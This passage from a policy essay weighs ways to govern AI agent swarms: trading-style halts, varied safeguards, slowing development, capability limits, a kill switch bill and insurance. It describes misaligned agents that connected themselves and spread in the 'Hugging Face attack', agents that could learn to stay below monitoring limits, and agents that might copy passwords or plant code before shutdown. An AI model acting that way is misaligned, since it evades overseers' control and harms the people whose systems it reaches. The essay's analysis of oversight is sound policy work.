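China's experience with circuit breakers was much worse. In January 2016, it introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after 7 percent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading halted, and regulators dropped the rule within the week.

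The network view gives the strongest support for halts, because they loosen the coupling between agents without requiring anyone to predict how the agents will interact. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend halts. To set a halt, an operator needs only something to measure and a limit. During OpenAI's July tests, agents that should not have communicated posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours, so a halt set at 100 messages would have stopped them that evening.

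But nobody was counting the messages, because OpenAI had not intended the service that carried them as a message board. Agents could also learn the limit and stay just below it. An operator can make that harder by measuring several things at once, such as messages, failed logins and connections to outside computers.

### Variety among suppliers and safeguards

Farmers learned the risks of monoculture long before software companies did. By 1970, about 80 percent of American corn carried a trait that saved seed companies from removing tassels by hand but made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of fungus. The fungus destroyed about 15 percent of the harvest. Seed companies returned to other varieties, and the disease did much less damage the following year.

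Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same lesson from the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They want governments to promote competition among AI companies, partly through models that anyone can download. They also favour having several regulators instead of one.

Variety works less well when suppliers all find the same things difficult. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because programmers made mistakes on the same hard parts of the task. The later finding that AI models from different companies share wrong answers fits this result. Kohli's simulated market suggests that variety also helps little when every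 model receives the same false news.

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt proposes "algorithmic preparedness", a set of five principles for writing rules that deal with large, unexpected harms as well as present ones. He wants the safeguards to be varied.

The arithmetic supports his view. If three safeguards each miss 1 percent of dangerous actions, and a tenth of those misses have causes common to all three, about one dangerous action in 1,000 will get past all of them. Cutting the shared portion to a hundredth reduces that to about one in 10,000. A regulator could reduce shared failures by requiring at least one safeguard that doesn't rely on a language model, such as a fixed spending limit or the physical absence of a network connection.

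Narayanan and Kapoor concede that competition and open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would promote both cautiously for now and be ready to change course, but a change would come too late for models already published.

### Resilience policies

Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy on resilience because they doubt that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophes. They look for measures that people with very different beliefs about AI could accept, and call most of them "no regret" policies. These include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring more technical experts into government, building early warning systems, and encouraging software makers to use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

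People who doubt that AI poses a new kind of risk would focus on stopping people from making or using weapons. A terrorist who gets advice on biological weapons from a chatbot still needs dangerous materials and laboratory equipment. Restricting those materials helps whether the advice came from AI, a library or a colleague.

Much of the evidence for this approach, and the main objection to it, comes from public health. Years of general research on coronaviruses allowed scientists at Moderna and the US government to settle on a vaccine design within days of seeing the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Regulators authorised the vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast, but well over a million people had already died.

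Resilience against AI could come too late in the same way. The network of computer emergency teams that followed the Morris worm took more than 15 years to build, while Amodei, who proposes slowing AI down, worries about what agents could do within six to 12 months. Some resilience policies are much quicker. For example, a legislature can protect whistleblowers in a single session. Others, such as rebuilding trust in the press, would be slow even if governments knew how to do it. A greater capacity to recover also wouldn't help with irreversible harms.

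### Slowing development

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, thinks these general precautions need more time to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand it. Second, after the Hugging Face attack, he fears that a swarm as misaligned as the one in that attack, but more capable, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

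He dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. He argues that there is plenty to study in current models, so an extra year or two would be useful. He is right to base his case on what researchers would learn.

Amodei wants each leading company to give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees have, so that they can check safety promises and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help because competition law may forbid some such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei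 2026) added an outline for legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

He takes the idea for the evaluators from banking, where some government supervisors work inside the banks. Their record is mixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

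AI evaluators have less power than bank supervisors. METR, for example, works under an agreement with Anthropic and can't issue orders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could say that the removals mattered, but readers still have to trust its judgment, much as depositors trust a bank supervisor's.

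The slowdown has a precedent in biology. In 1974, leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met the next year at Asilomar in California to discuss safeguards, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules. Scientists largely observed the halt, but it may not have prevented any harm, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than many had feared. It was also easier to arrange than a halt in AI would be. The government paid for much of the DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, whereas AI companies are spending their investors' money in a race with one another.

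Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that this race is dangerous but objects to letting him set its pace. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. If the leading companies design a slowdown, it could preserve their lead, whatever their motives. This supports having a legislature set the terms, which Amodei now also wants, but it is a weak argument against slowing down.

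### Agreed capability limits

On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that companies limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Such limits require a way to measure capability, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

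To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text one word (or fragment of a word) at a time and records the probability p that the model gave to each actual next word. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that gave every actual word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words.

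Existing rules are mostly based on how much computing a company used to train a model. Perplexity has the advantage of measuring the result. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent progress comes from using computing more efficiently, which a limit on computing would miss.

Anthropic responded four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many of a model's most useful and dangerous abilities come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. Companies could also game the measure,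 and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The Hugging Face attack supports Kaplan's objection. Most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and a perplexity score would have shown neither tendency. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other measures, including how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents. These measures track the danger more directly but are harder to compare between companies.

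OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Proof of adequate safeguards is also hard to define. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it would like to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. OpenAI admits that AI safety cases will be harder to make rigorous than those in aviation, because new abilities appear at each step.

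### A ban on large swarms

Davenport's proposed ban would limit the size of a group of agents, perhaps to fewer than ten, but not the agents' intelligence. He quotes a Google DeepMind paper that calls ease of monitoring the most important condition for governing a shared system. Under the paper's approach, agents would monitor one another, which it describes as an unsolved problem. Davenport would rather have people do the monitoring.

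His proposal follows from the view that networks fail in ways no single agent does, but a limit on the number of agents is a poor way to apply that view. In July, OpenAI started thousands of separate tests without meaning to run a swarm, and the agents connected themselves. A company could also get around the limit by dividing 10,000 agents into groups of nine that pass messages through a shared file. And a ban would rule out useful work, since the 10,000 agents Davenport objects to solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

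Explosives law suggests a better design. Many countries limit how much explosive a building may hold and how close it may be to other buildings, so that one explosion is unlikely to set off another. A similar rule for AI agents would limit how many other agents each one can contact and what it can send them. It would aim to stop cascades from growing, while letting a large group work if contact between its parts was limited enough. Nobody has yet tested such a rule on deployed agents.

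### Government power to shut down a model

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system in an emergency, such as a loss of control. Companies would also have to keep a working way to stop their systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

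Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have brought in at least $500 million the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue from a system that only just met that threshold.

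The bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it. The attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Legislators could close this gap with a short amendment.

Emergency stops, an old engineering precaution, are useful when stopping the machine also stops the harm. At Three Mile Island, the chain reaction was stopped within seconds, but the core still partly melted. An AI agent may likewise have copied passwords or planted harmful code before anyone stops it. Whoever orders the shutdown then also needs people who can find and repair the damage.

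Restricting an AI model can cut off more people than the government intended. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls. People who were using the models to find and fix security flaws also lost access. If many hospitals and power companies depended on one model, an order to shut it down could itself cause them all to fail at once.

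The New York Sun describes Delangue as ambivalent about the bill. He supports mandatory reporting but has not endorsed the power to shut models down. His company hosts models for anyone to download, and an order to the original developer could not stop copies already running on other people's computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly to policies that restrict powerful AI to a few companies. They argue that such policies make everyone depend on those companies and the safeguards they choose, so a stolen model or a failed safeguard does more damage. The policies also leave fewer outside researchers able to study the models closely. This objection applies less strongly to an emergency power to stop a particular system than to licensing rules that limit who may build one.

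### What current law covers

The European Union has the most developed binding rules. Its AI Act creates a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is the risk that the most capable models could cause serious, widespread harm to health, safety or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that provide these models must test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

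Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American federal policy relies more on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it is not intended to license models. But the export controls on Anthropic came in the same month, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that together they amount to a licensing system in practice.

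California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical incidents. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody was hurt, would not count on that ground. Members of Congress disagree about whether federal law should replace such state rules or set a minimum that states can exceed.

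All these rules mainly regulate one company and its model at a time. The preamble to the EU's Act mentions that an event could set off a "chain reaction", and the EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies to consider whether their models might collude or conflict with other AI systems. Those provisions could cover a swarm of agents owned by a single company. But they don't require two companies to test their agents together, and they don't make anyone responsible for what the agents do as a group.

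Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects this gap to matter as agents from different owners begin to negotiate prices and choose job applicants. He thinks a few large platforms will probably control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers the arrangement in financial markets, where several institutions hold different powers. He also asks whether a person harmed by many agents at once could reach anyone with the authority to remedy the harm.

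Financial regulators needed almost five months to explain the Flash Crash, partly because the records were scattered among many exchanges and brokers. In 2012, they ordered the industry to build a single record of every order and trade. A similar record of dealings between agents would let investigators trace a failure across companies. But the financial version took more than a decade to complete, and it covers simple orders to buy and sell. A record of agents' conversations would be much larger and contain their owners' secrets.

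### Whether insurers will cover AI

Insurers can act as private inspectors. In 1865, the boilers of the American steamboat Sultana exploded, killing more than 1,000 people. The Hartford Steam Boiler company opened the next year, and its engineers inspected boilers before insuring them and during the coverage. This sort of precedent appeals to people who regard AI accidents as ordinary, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

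Insurers already cover some AI losses. Munich Re has insured companies against poor performance by AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover chatbot mistakes in 2025. But in November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI.

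The insurers worry most that claims will arrive together. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used AI, but not 10,000 losses at once from an AI supplier's mistake.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI agents, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a claim every year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 a year and will almost never see 40. If they all come from a flaw in one shared model, which appears on average once in 500 years, the expected number is still 20 a year. But the insurer will owe nothing in most years and then 10,000 claims at once, which premiums set to cover 20 claims a year would take 500 years to fund.

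Governments have stepped in when private insurers faced losses of this sort. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what American nuclear companies could owe after an accident and promised public money above what private insurers would cover. In 2002, Congress agreed to share the cost of large terrorist attacks after many insurers had stopped covering terrorism. A similar scheme could keep AI insurance available, but it would give insurers less reason to inspect, since taxpayers would bear the largest losses, those caused by a shared flaw.
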